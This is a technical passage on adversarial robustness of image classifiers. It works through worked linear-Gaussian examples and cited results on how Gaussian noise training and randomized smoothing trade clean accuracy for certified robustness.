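Because of the constant 800, the proved minimum is much smaller than the noise Gaussian smoothing uses. For a budget of 8/255 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the formula requires an average noise level of at least about 0.09 per pixel on CIFAR-10, which a classifier can tolerate. On ImageNet it requires 0.61, well over half of the pixel range. Blum and colleagues did not try to improve the constant. Gaussian noise meets the guarantee with the same growth in $d$, so only the constant is uncertain. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly concludes that, when noise is drawn independently for each pixel, other distributions depend on $d$ in essentially the same way as Gaussian noise.

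In practice, a good network can need less noise than the matching rule suggests. Blum and colleagues combined smoothing with a form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and certified 62.6% of test images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, using noise of only $\sigma = 0.12$. That radius corresponds to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.435, or 3.6 times $\sigma$, which can be certified only if the network gives nearly all noisy copies of an image the same label. At the same ratio, the usual radius of 8/255 would still need a noise level of about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and more than 3 on ImageNet.

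Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually "dominate the useful information in the images", but this depends on how much information the extra pixels add. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64, raised $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and found similar curves of certified accuracy at all three sizes. This fits the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, but the added noise can be averaged out in an enlarged image because neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of one another. Averaging each block of four pixels in the largest version halves the noise from 0.24 to 0.12, with hardly any loss of content.

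Real photographs lie somewhere between that case and one in which every pixel carries new information, because averaging preserves their broad shapes but removes fine texture. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for any voting classifier. A particular network may resist more attacks than such a guarantee covers, and a method that uses knowledge of the network or the images may need less noise. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the images before smoothing, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

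## What uniform smoothing discards: a linear example worked in full

The information that separates two classes is rarely spread evenly across the directions of input space, so isotropic noise hides some of it more than the rest. For two Gaussian classes, we can calculate exactly which features the noise hides, how much this lowers accuracy, and whether another robust classifier could have avoided the loss.

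### The best weights with and without noise

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given the label, the input $x$ is Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so the two classes have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same shape. The matrix $\Sigma$ has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. A linear classifier with weights $w$ returns the sign of $w\cdot x$.

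The classifier is right when $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive. This quantity is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, so the clean accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

Setting the gradient of the fraction to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto \mu$. The best weights are therefore $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, or any positive multiple of it, which gives the same decisions. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, and no non-linear classifier has higher clean accuracy on these data.

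Noise training leaves the class centres where they are and adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance in every direction. The noisy inputs are again Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma+\sigma^2 I$, so the best weights become

$$w = (\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mu .$$

Ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$, gives weights of this form. With squared loss, a gradient penalty gives the same weights, because Bishop's equivalence is exact for a linear model. With cross-entropy, a network trained on unlimited noisy data would also learn this rule, however flexible it was, because the log-odds between the classes are exactly $2\,w\cdot x$.

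If the features are independent, with variances $v_i$, the weight on feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{v_i+\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu_i}{v_i}\cdot\frac{v_i}{v_i+\sigma^2}.$$

The first factor is the weight without noise, and the second is the shrinkage that noise causes. The shrinkage depends only on the variance $v_i$, so noise shrinks the weights most on the features that vary least within a class, however well those features separate the classes.

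### Two features, one broad and one sharp

The example has two independent features. The broad one has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the sharp one has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05. On its own, the broad feature gives a clean accuracy of $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$. The sharp feature alone gives $\Phi(4) = 99.997\%$ because its values hardly vary, even though its class centres are close together.

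An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ can lower $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

Without noise, the weights are $(1/1,\; 0.2/0.0025) = (1, 80)$. The three quantities in the formula are

$$w\cdot\mu = 1 + 16 = 17, \qquad w^\top\Sigma w = 1 + 16 = 17, \qquad \|w\|_2 = \sqrt{6401} \approx 80.0 .$$

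The clean accuracy is $\Phi(17/\sqrt{17}) = \Phi(4.12) = 99.998\%$. At a budget of 0.28, the robust accuracy is $\Phi\big((17 - 22.4)/4.12\big) = \Phi(-1.31) = 9.5\%$. The attacker succeeds because the sharp feature's centre is only 0.2 from the midpoint between the classes, so a change of 0.28 moves a typical input past that midpoint.

With noise at $\sigma = 0.5$, the variances seen in training are 1.25 and 0.2525, so the weights are $(1/1.25,\; 0.2/0.2525) \approx (0.80, 0.79)$. Now

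$$w\cdot\mu = 0.958, \qquad w^\top\Sigma w = 0.642, \qquad \|w\|_2 = 1.126 .$$

The clean accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.958/0.801) = \Phi(1.197) = 88.4\%$, and the robust accuracy rises to $\Phi\big((0.958 - 0.315)/0.801\big) = \Phi(0.803) = 78.9\%$.

In the training data, the noise widens the sharp feature's spread, so its centre is 0.4 standard deviations from the midpoint instead of 4. A classifier with weights $(1, 80)$ would label only 66.4% of the noisy inputs correctly, compared with 83.6% for the weights learned with noise. At test time the noise is gone and the sharp feature is as informative as before, but the classifier trained with noise hardly uses it. Its accuracy is 88.4%, little better than the 84.1% from the broad feature alone.

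Noise lowers accuracy when the classifier depends on a feature whose spread and class separation are both small compared with $\sigma$. A small spread alone is not enough. If the sharp feature had a mean of 2, noise would shrink its weight by the same factor of about 100, but the remaining weight of 7.9 would still dominate, and clean accuracy would stay practically at 100%.

### Whether another robust classifier could do better

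The noise costs 11.6 percentage points of clean accuracy. To find out how much of this is unavoidable, one needs the classifier with the highest robust accuracy at a given budget. Setting the gradient of the robust-accuracy fraction to zero gives

$$\mu - \varepsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|_2} = c\,\Sigma w, \qquad c = \frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive number changes no decision, so one can choose its length to make $c = 1$. Moving the second term to the right-hand side then gives $\mu = (\Sigma + \lambda I)\,w$, and therefore

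$$w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \lambda\|w\|_2 = \varepsilon .$$

This is the noise-trained classifier with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. It is the best linear classifier for the budget $\varepsilon = \sigma^2\|w\|_2$, which is $0.25 \times 1.126 = 0.281$ in the example. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, $\lambda\|w\|_2$ rises steadily from 0 towards $\|\mu\|_2$, so every noise level is best for exactly one budget. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the same pair of equations. Once the budget reaches $\|\mu\|_2$, the attacker can move both class centres to the same point, and no classifier can beat guessing.

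Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that a non-linear classifier can't improve on this. Their argument uses an attacker who moves every input of class $+1$ by $-z$ and every input of class $-1$ by $+z$, where $z = \varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$. The attacked classes are still Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma$ and centres at $\pm(\mu - z)$, and the best classifier for them has weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$. The robust optimum satisfies $\mu - z = \Sigma w$, so these weights equal $w$. No classifier does better than $w$ against this attack, so none does better against an attacker who can also choose other changes.

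In the example, $z$ is about $(0.200, 0.198)$. It moves the centre of the positive class from $(1, 0.2)$ to $(0.80, 0.002)$, which almost erases the sharp feature. A classifier that must withstand this attacker should therefore put little weight on that feature.

The best classifier for two Gaussian classes is also unique, except on a set of inputs with zero probability. Any classifier that reaches the same robust accuracy at this budget must therefore make the same decisions and have the same clean accuracy. Here $A_0$ is 99.998%, while $A^*$ and $A_m$ are both 88.4%. The full loss of 11.6 points is therefore unavoidable, and noise training causes no further loss.

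| Noise level $\sigma$ | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.28$ | Budget for which these weights are best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 80) | 99.998% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 0.05 | (1.00, 40) | 99.997% | 16.2% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | (0.99, 16) | 99.95% | 40.7% | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | (0.94, 3.08) | 94.9% | 75.4% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.79) | 88.4% | 78.9% | 0.28 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.20) | 86.0% | 78.2% | 0.54 |

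The loss of clean accuracy is tiny for budgets up to about 0.16, then climbs steeply around 0.2, the distance from the sharp feature's centre to the midpoint. It starts slowly because clean accuracy is at its maximum when $\sigma = 0$, and a slight turn away from a maximum lowers accuracy by almost nothing. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) proved a version of this for $\ell_\infty$ attackers in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*. They showed that the unavoidable loss grows at most in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ for small budgets, and suggested that it could be negligible in many applications. In the example, however, a budget counts as small only while it is below 0.2.

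The loss of clean accuracy also levels off. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the weights become proportional to $\mu$ and clean accuracy settles at 85.1%. The loss is limited because the model is linear, the data are unlimited and the direction from one class centre to the other remains useful. A deep network trained on a finite set of noisy photographs has no such limit on how much accuracy it can lose.

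With a budget of 0.28, someone might still prefer $\sigma = 0.25$ to 0.5, since it gains 6.5 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.5 points of robust accuracy. A linear classifier that maximises a weighted average of the two accuracies also has the ridge form, as long as its robust accuracy is above one half. The gradient condition again makes $\mu$ a combination of $\Sigma w$ and $w$, and both coefficients are then positive, so some noise level produces the same classifier.

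Deng and Tian, in *Towards Understanding the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion in a different setting. They considered only linear classifiers, on two spherical Gaussian classes with different variances. Moving from the clean optimum to the robust one shifts the boundary without turning it, whereas in the two-feature example the boundary turns. They showed that training with random noise, which they call "data-randomized training", reaches every compromise between the two optima as the noise strength varies. In their numerical examples, moving towards the robust optimum cut the adversarial error steeply while the clean error rose slowly.

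Deng and Tian's result is weaker evidence about whether noise training loses more accuracy than robustness requires. They showed that noise training is as good as other linear methods. But when two spherical classes have different variances, the most accurate boundary is curved, and they did not compare noise training with curved boundaries. A non-linear classifier might therefore be equally robust and more accurate.

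### When robustness costs nothing

The unavoidable loss of accuracy in the example occurs because the two features have different variances. If the variances were equal, adding $\lambda I$ to $\Sigma$ would only rescale the weights. The clean optimum would then also be the robust optimum at every $\ell_2$ budget below $\|\mu\|_2$, and noise of any strength would leave the decisions unchanged. More generally, Bhagoji and colleagues state that there is no trade-off when the attacker measures changes in the same norm that describes the spread of the data.

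Unequal class frequencies bring the trade-off back, even for spherical classes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) showed that the robust optimum keeps its direction but moves its threshold further in favour of the more common class. The paper illustrates this with $\|\mu\|_2 = 1$, unit variance, a budget of 0.5 and a positive class that makes up 20% of the data. Its formulas give a clean accuracy of 88.8% for the clean optimum and 86.3% for the robust one. Noise training with $\sigma = 1$ gives the same robust threshold, so here too its entire loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable.

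*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes vulnerability in the same terms, as a mismatch between the attacker's distance and the distance natural to the data. It studies the same two Gaussian classes but fits their mean and covariance by maximum likelihood under an $\ell_2$ attack. The fitted mean stays correct, while each variance $v$ becomes

$$\frac{v}{2} + a + \sqrt{a v + \frac{v^2}{4}},$$

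where $a$ grows with the budget. This adds between $a$ and $2a$ to every variance, with slightly more for broad features than for sharp ones. Adversarial training with this loss therefore behaves almost like isotropic noise, though not exactly, because it maximises a likelihood and not the number of correct answers.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found a similar resemblance on real data when they predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. Increasing the $\ell_2$ budget in adversarial training changed the coefficients much as increasing the penalty does in ridge regression. But once the budget was large enough, adversarial training set every coefficient to zero, whereas ridge regression only keeps shrinking them toward zero.

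### An attacker who can change every feature a little

Noise training loses this optimality when the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Such an attacker can lower $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the $\ell_1$ norm replaces the $\ell_2$ norm in the formula for robust accuracy. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the optimum for any norm as $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$, where $z$ is the permitted shift that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart. For independent features and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker moves each mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$, or all the way if it is closer than that. The best weights are then

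$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon,\, 0)}{v_i}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ rule gives no weight to features whose means are smaller than the budget. Dobriban and colleagues note that this fits an earlier theorem by Tsipras and colleagues about features that are only weakly related to the label. Isotropic noise never sets a weight to zero, and it shrinks each weight according to the feature's variance, whereas the $\ell_\infty$ rule depends on the size of the feature's mean.

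A problem with 101 independent features shows the difference. One is the sharp feature from before, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05. The other 100 are weak, each with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.5. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.1, so the attacker can cancel the mean of every weak feature but not that of the sharp one.

| Classifier | Weight on the sharp feature | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.1 |
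|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 | 0.2 | 99.998% | 95.5% |
| Best $\ell_\infty$-robust classifier | 40 | 0 | 99.997% | 97.7% |
| Noise training, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.79 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 20.1% |

The noise suppresses the one feature that survives the attack and leaves the classifier relying on 100 features that the attacker can reverse. In this example, any amount of noise lowers robust accuracy. Noise training loses 9.5 points of accuracy, of which only about 0.001 points are unavoidable. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.32, however, the same noise-trained classifier is the best possible.

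These features were chosen to make noise fail, but noise can be harmless with other features. In the original two-feature problem with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the best weights are $(0.9, 40)$, and noise with $\sigma \approx 0.045$ produces the same decisions. Two features leave little room for the noise-trained rule to differ from the best one, but with many features of different sizes and variances, a single $\sigma$ can't in general reproduce a rule that treats each feature separately.

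For some data, no method helps against adversarial examples. Dan and colleagues compare two problems in which every feature has unit variance and the best clean accuracy is $\Phi(6)$. In the first, the classes differ only in a single feature with mean 6. In the second, the difference is spread evenly over $d$ features with mean $6/\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $6/\sqrt{d}$ barely affects the first problem. In the second, the same attacker can remove the class difference from every feature, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

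### Why non-linear models can lose more

Two Gaussian classes with the same covariance are a favourable case for noise training because they remain Gaussian with equal covariance after blurring, so the best boundary stays flat. For most other data, blurring changes the shape of the best boundary, and robustness may not require that change.

In one dimension, let class $+1$ always lie at 0, and let class $-1$ lie at $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. A classifier that answers $+1$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ makes no mistakes, even if an attacker shifts each input by any amount less than 0.5, so robustness to these shifts requires no loss of accuracy. Now suppose the classifier is trained on inputs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. At $x = 1$, up to a shared constant, the noisy density of class $+1$ is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$. Half of class $-1$ is centred at this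 point and half is two units away, so its density is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.568$.

A network that learns the noisy data perfectly therefore outputs $+1$ at $x = 1$ and, by symmetry, at $x = -1$. It mislabels every clean input of class $-1$, so with equally frequent classes its clean accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, all of it extra loss. This happens only when $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.91, nearly the distance between neighbouring points. A linear classifier cannot separate these classes, so only a non-linear model can lose this accuracy.

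When the budget $\varepsilon$ is small, robustness alone should not require such large changes to a flexible classifier. For a broad class of two-class problems, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that the best robust boundary lies within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of the best clean boundary if the clean boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners.

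Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, studied how blurring affects the vote used in randomized smoothing, for problems where one class occupies several separate regions. When the regions are far apart, training on noisy inputs shrinks each of them, and the vote has lower clean accuracy than it would with a base classifier trained on clean inputs. When the regions are close together, noise training can help. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that real images fall into the close-together case. But both classifiers in that comparison vote over noisy copies at test time, so the benefit on images does not mean that noise training beats an ordinary classifier on clean inputs.

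## How strong noise moves the boundaries between classes

In the one-dimensional example above, strong noise made a perfect learner assign every point of class $-1$ to the class between them. An exact formula gives the outcome for any set of training points. In this formula, noise spreads each label equally in every direction, so the learner can give a point its neighbours' label instead of its own.

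### Noise training as a vote among training points

Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, derived the formula by working out where a noisy input came from. Take $N$ training inputs $x_i$ whose labels $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$. Noise training picks one at random, adds Gaussian noise and keeps the label. A noisy copy that lands at a point $x$ could have started from any of the training inputs, but the nearer ones are likelier sources. Under squared loss, the best prediction at $x$ is the average label of all the copies that land there:

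$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

The prediction at $x$ is an average of the training labels, with weights that depend only on each training point's distance from $x$. A model that can represent any function learns exactly this average when trained on unlimited noisy copies of the training data. Training with cross-entropy leads to the same decisions, because the best predicted probability of a class is that class's share of the total weight.

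Statisticians call this average "kernel regression" and $\sigma$ the "bandwidth". The method works when nearby points have similar labels. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) therefore recommends a bandwidth that is neither too small nor too large, so that distant points with different labels get little weight.

When $\sigma$ is small compared with the distances, the nearest training point decides almost alone. If the nearest point is 10 away and the next is 10.5 away, then at $\sigma = 0.5$ the nearest has nearly a billion times the weight. When $\sigma$ is very large, all the weights are almost equal and the more common class wins everywhere. If the classes are equally common, expanding the exponentials shows that the boundary near the data approaches

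$$x\cdot(m_+ - m_-) = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_+ - q_-),$$

where $m$ is the average input of a class and $q$ is the average squared length of its inputs. Strong enough noise thus flattens any boundary, however intricate, into a plane at right angles to the line between the class averages. If the two averages coincide, the more compact class wins everywhere near the data, as it did in the one-dimensional example.

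Moderate noise can improve test accuracy. Koistinen and Holmstrom trained small networks to separate two Gaussian classes in four dimensions, one twice as wide as the other. With 44 training points, noise reduced the error rate from 28.1% to 18.9%, where the best possible rate is 11.6%. With 176 points, it reduced the rate from 21.0% to 14.5%. They chose the noise level for each class from the data, which gave about 0.8 for the compact class and 1.6 for the wide one. Both levels fell as the training set grew. Noise training as a defence instead uses one $\sigma$ for all the data and sets it by the size of the perturbation the attacker is allowed.

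A network trained on photographs does not reach the optimum that the formula describes. At the usual noise levels, the exact average would nearly always copy the label of the nearest training image, which classifies photographs poorly. Networks do better because they learn patterns that many images share. The formula is more useful as a guide to the direction in which noise pushes them.

### When neighbours outvote a training point

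*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) uses this vote to examine which labellings of the training points a model can still fit under noise. Its theorem assumes at least three training points and a model that can fit every labelling of them without noise. Deep networks come close to this, since they can memorise even random labels. The theorem gives a threshold noise level $\vartheta$ below which the noise-trained model can still fit every labelling and above which there is at least one it can't fit.

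The proof gives one point the label $-1$ and all the others $+1$. At the lone point, its own vote has weight 1, and it loses if the other votes together weigh more. For Gaussian noise, the threshold is therefore the noise level at which the most crowded point is about to lose:

$$\max_i \sum_{j\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|_2^2/2\vartheta^2} = 1 .$$

The sum grows with the noise level and approaches $N-1$, so it eventually passes 1 if there are three or more points, but never with only two. A larger training set lowers the noise level at which this happens, but slowly. If a point had 50,000 others at distance $D$, they would together outweigh it once $\sigma$ exceeded about $D/4.65$.

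Gao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with nine points in the plane, of which only $(1, \tfrac12)$ has the label $-1$. They spread the noise evenly over a disc of radius $\sigma$, so each point affects the classification only within a distance $\sigma$ of itself.

- At $\sigma = 1/8$, no disc reaches another point, and all nine points keep their labels.
- At $\sigma = 1/2$, the disc around $(1, 0)$ just reaches the lone point. The vote there is tied, so the point no longer gets the label $-1$.
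- At $\sigma = 2$, at least three neighbours reach the lone point and outvote it.

With Gaussian noise, the threshold for the same nine points is about 0.52. The lone point's nearest neighbour is 0.5 away, so a classifier could label all nine correctly and withstand any change shorter than 0.25. Noise above the threshold makes the classifier mislabel the lone point, even though robustness to changes that small does not require this error.

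Gao and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to noise-trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). Each network used the same noise level in training and in the smoothing vote. On all four datasets, clean accuracy fell as the noise level rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. Robust accuracy, which they measured with a 20-step attack designed for smoothed classifiers, rose at first and then fell, and it stayed below clean accuracy. They concluded that smoothing lowers test accuracy too much before it gives satisfactory robustness.

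They also tested noise training and voting separately. Networks that voted without noise training lost accuracy at much lower noise levels than noise-trained networks. Noise-trained networks that did not vote had robust accuracy comparable to those that did, especially at low noise, though the non-voting networks were tested with an ordinary 20-step PGD attack. Much of the robustness, and of the loss in accuracy, therefore seems to come from the training.

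In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues gave every MNIST image a random digit as its label and trained a small network for 200 passes through the data, repeating this 30 times. Without noise, the network reached 100% training accuracy every time. With noise, training accuracy fell steadily as $\sigma$ rose, while test accuracy stayed near 10%, the rate for guessing. Voting over noisy copies lowered training accuracy further.

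This agrees with the theorem, since randomly labelled neighbours often have different labels and outweigh one another in the average. But a network of limited size, trained for a limited number of passes, may also fail to memorise noisy copies of the images even at noise levels where the exact average would still label every training image correctly. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

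The theorem limits which labellings a model can fit on its training points, but it does not by itself prove that test accuracy falls. Strong noise rules out labellings in which a point's label differs from most of the labels around it. Real labels mostly match those of their neighbours, so the model may still be able to fit the true labelling at noise levels well above the threshold. If it can't, some of the points it fails to fit may be mislabelled or misleading images that it is better off ignoring. Gao and colleagues note that if the model can still fit the true labelling, it may need fewer examples to find it, because noise has ruled out some of the alternatives. Noise lowers test accuracy when it prevents the model from fitting correct labels that it also needs to classify test images.

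### Why some classes lose more than others

Randomized smoothing moves the boundaries a second time, because the result of the vote at prediction time can differ from the network's label for the clean image. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that this vote shrinks certain decision regions, the sets of inputs that a classifier gives the same label.

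Suppose that one class's region fits entirely inside a ball of radius $R$. With $c$ classes, a class needs at least a share $1/c$ of the votes to win. The region shrinks whenever $\sigma$ exceeds $R\sqrt{c}/\sqrt{2(d-1)}$, and it vanishes whenever $\sigma$ exceeds $R\sqrt{c/d}$. The dimension $d$ matters because the noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and when that is well above $R$, the class gets almost no votes even at the centre of the ball. With two classes and $R = 1$, the region vanishes at $\sigma = 0.651$ in 3 dimensions and at $\sigma = 0.141$ in 50 dimensions.

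Regions that extend to infinity can shrink too. Consider a cone whose sides make an angle $\theta$ with its axis. A point on the axis at distance $h$ from the tip has room of about $h\tan\theta$ on every side, while the sideways part of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d-1}$ long. The vote therefore pushes the tip back by about

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{d-1}}{\tan\theta} .$$

For two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, about a third as large. Even a very blunt cone shrinks a lot in high dimension. With $\theta = 80°$ and $\sigma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10, the estimated shrinkage is 2.4, nearly five times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 used earlier. Every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks when there are two classes, while the proof for ten classes covers angles up to about 83° on CIFAR-10.

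Classes have regions of different shapes, so they do not all lose the same amount of accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues found that, before any vote, networks trained without noise on CIFAR-10 had accuracies between 78% and 96% for the ten classes.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Lowest and highest class accuracy, vote without noise training | Lowest and highest class accuracy, vote with noise training | Approximate overall accuracy with noise training |
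|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0%, 100% | 67.8%, 93.4% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 0%, 72% | 55.4%, 89.2% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0%, 98% | 42.4%, 81.9% | 64% |
| 1 | not measured | 20.8%, 72.8% | 47% |
| 3 | not measured | 1.2%, 41.0% | 18% |

The last column follows from two reported averages of the certified radius, one that counts misclassified images as zero and one that leaves them out. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of images classified correctly. Cats had the lowest accuracy at both $\sigma = 0.12$ and $\sigma = 1$.

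For a network trained without noise, accuracy under the vote at $\sigma = 0.5$ was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one, so the network must have given nearly every noisy image the same label. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy fell from 78% without a vote to 10% with a vote at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0% at $\sigma = 0.5$.

The ball theorem explains less about networks trained with noise. Mohapatra and colleagues deduce from it that if a class's region lies within the range of the training images, no input in that region can have a positive certified radius once $\sigma$ reaches 0.708. But at $\sigma = 1$, their noise-trained networks classified about 47% of images correctly, with an average certified radius of 1.07. These networks' class regions must extend far beyond the range of ordinary images, as expected when noise pushes training inputs outside that range.

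Noise training narrows the gap between classes without closing it. It tends to enlarge compact classes, whereas the vote shrinks them, and the two effects need not cancel. In one dimension, let class 1 always lie at 0, and let class 2 lie at $-1$ with probability 80% and at $+9$ otherwise. If the classes are equally common and $\sigma = 2$, the weights at $-1$ are

$$0.5\,e^{-1/8} \approx 0.441 \ \text{ for class 1}, \qquad 0.4 \ \text{ for class 2}.$$

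A perfect learner therefore assigns $-1$ to class 1. A vote at the same noise level does not correct the mistake, because 58% of the noisy copies of $-1$ fall in class 1's enlarged region. Accuracy is 100% on class 1 and 20% on class 2. The few inputs at $+9$ pull class 2's average to $+1$, on the opposite side of class 1 from $-1$, and at high noise the class averages determine the boundary. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that, for clusters arranged this way, class 1's region grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$.

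As in the earlier one-dimensional example, the entire drop is extra accuracy lost at budgets below 0.5, and it occurs only when the noise level is high, here above about 1.5.

In other arrangements, enlarging a class makes the vote more accurate. Pal and Sulam describe two narrow strips of one class with a thin gap between them. If the network was trained on clean data, the vote misclassifies both strips. Training with noise makes the network assign the gap to the same class as the strips, and the merged strip is wide enough for the vote to misclassify only the points in the gap. They also found that the best noise level for training can differ from the level used in the vote.

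Mohapatra and colleagues trained networks on more noisy copies of each image at every step. At $\sigma = 0.25$, going from one copy to ten raised the lowest class accuracy from 55% to 68%, but using 50 copies lowered it to 48%. At $\sigma = 0.5$ with 50 copies, the lowest class accuracy was 0%. Extra copies only make the estimate of the average loss more accurate and don't change the ideal solution, so the drop at 50 copies more likely comes from how the networks were trained than from the geometry of the classes. Mohapatra and colleagues instead took it as a sign of a more fundamental problem with noise training.

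### Do overlapping noise clouds erase the classes?

The clouds of noise around two training images from different classes do not overlap almost completely, even though the noise is much longer than the distance between the images. The accuracy loss is commonly attributed to such an overlap, which would leave the network nothing to learn.

Take two inputs a distance $D$ apart, pick one at random and add Gaussian noise. The best guess is the input nearer to the noisy copy. This guess fails only if the noise along the line between the inputs carries the copy past the midpoint. As with the linear score earlier, the guess is therefore right with probability

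$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right).$$

With pixel values from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images that typically differ by 0.1 at each coordinate are about 5.5 apart. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ has a length of about 55, ten times that distance, yet guessing that a noisy image came from the nearer original is still right 99.7% of the time. Only the part of the noise along the line between the two images affects this guess. The rest is at right angles to the line and doesn't make either image the likelier source.

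This can remain true even with a large training set. Suppose a model stores 50,000 images and matches a noisy copy of one of them to the nearest stored image. If every image of another class is at least $10.2\,\sigma$ from the original, the chance that any of them is nearer to the copy than the original is stays below 1%. The length of the noise therefore cannot by itself explain the low accuracies in the table, but three other causes can.

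Two classes may differ only in a fine detail whose total length is small compared with $\sigma$. For example, a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours has 48 coordinates. If the classes differ only there, by 0.1 per coordinate, the distance between them is $D = 0.69$, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the best possible guess from a noisy image is right only 76% of the time. On clean images the patch would be enough to identify the class, but a network trained with noise has learned to rely on it less, as with the sharp feature in the linear example.

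A region can have boundaries in many directions, so most noisy copies of an image can leave it even if few cross any one boundary. Suppose an image lies midway between two parallel walls, each $3\sigma$ away. Only 0.27% of noisy copies cross either wall. With 1,000 such pairs of walls at right angles to one another, only $0.9973^{1000}$, or about 7%, of copies stay inside. The regions described by Mohapatra and colleagues shrink in the same way.

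The best guess between two known images relies on having both images, but a network must classify test images that were not in its training data. It also has limited size and a limited number of noisy examples to learn from. If it cannot remove the noise and keep every useful detail, training favours whatever lowers the average loss on noisy images, and accuracy on clean images may fall.

### Directions along the data and directions off it

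Image datasets vary strongly in only some directions of input space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) measured this with principal component analysis. On CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. On MNIST, 153 of 784 account for 95%. The images therefore lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the input space.

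Isotropic noise is equally strong in every direction, including those along which images barely vary. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 28, but its component along the 216 main directions of variation has a length of only about 7. A network that learned to ignore the other 2,856 directions would remove most of the noise, which helps explain how networks can classify such noisy images at all.

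A change along the surface can turn one plausible image into another, perhaps of a different class, but Melamed and colleagues point out that a change at right angles to the surface brings the image no closer to any other class. Sensitivity to changes at right angles does not help clean accuracy, so removing it should do no harm.

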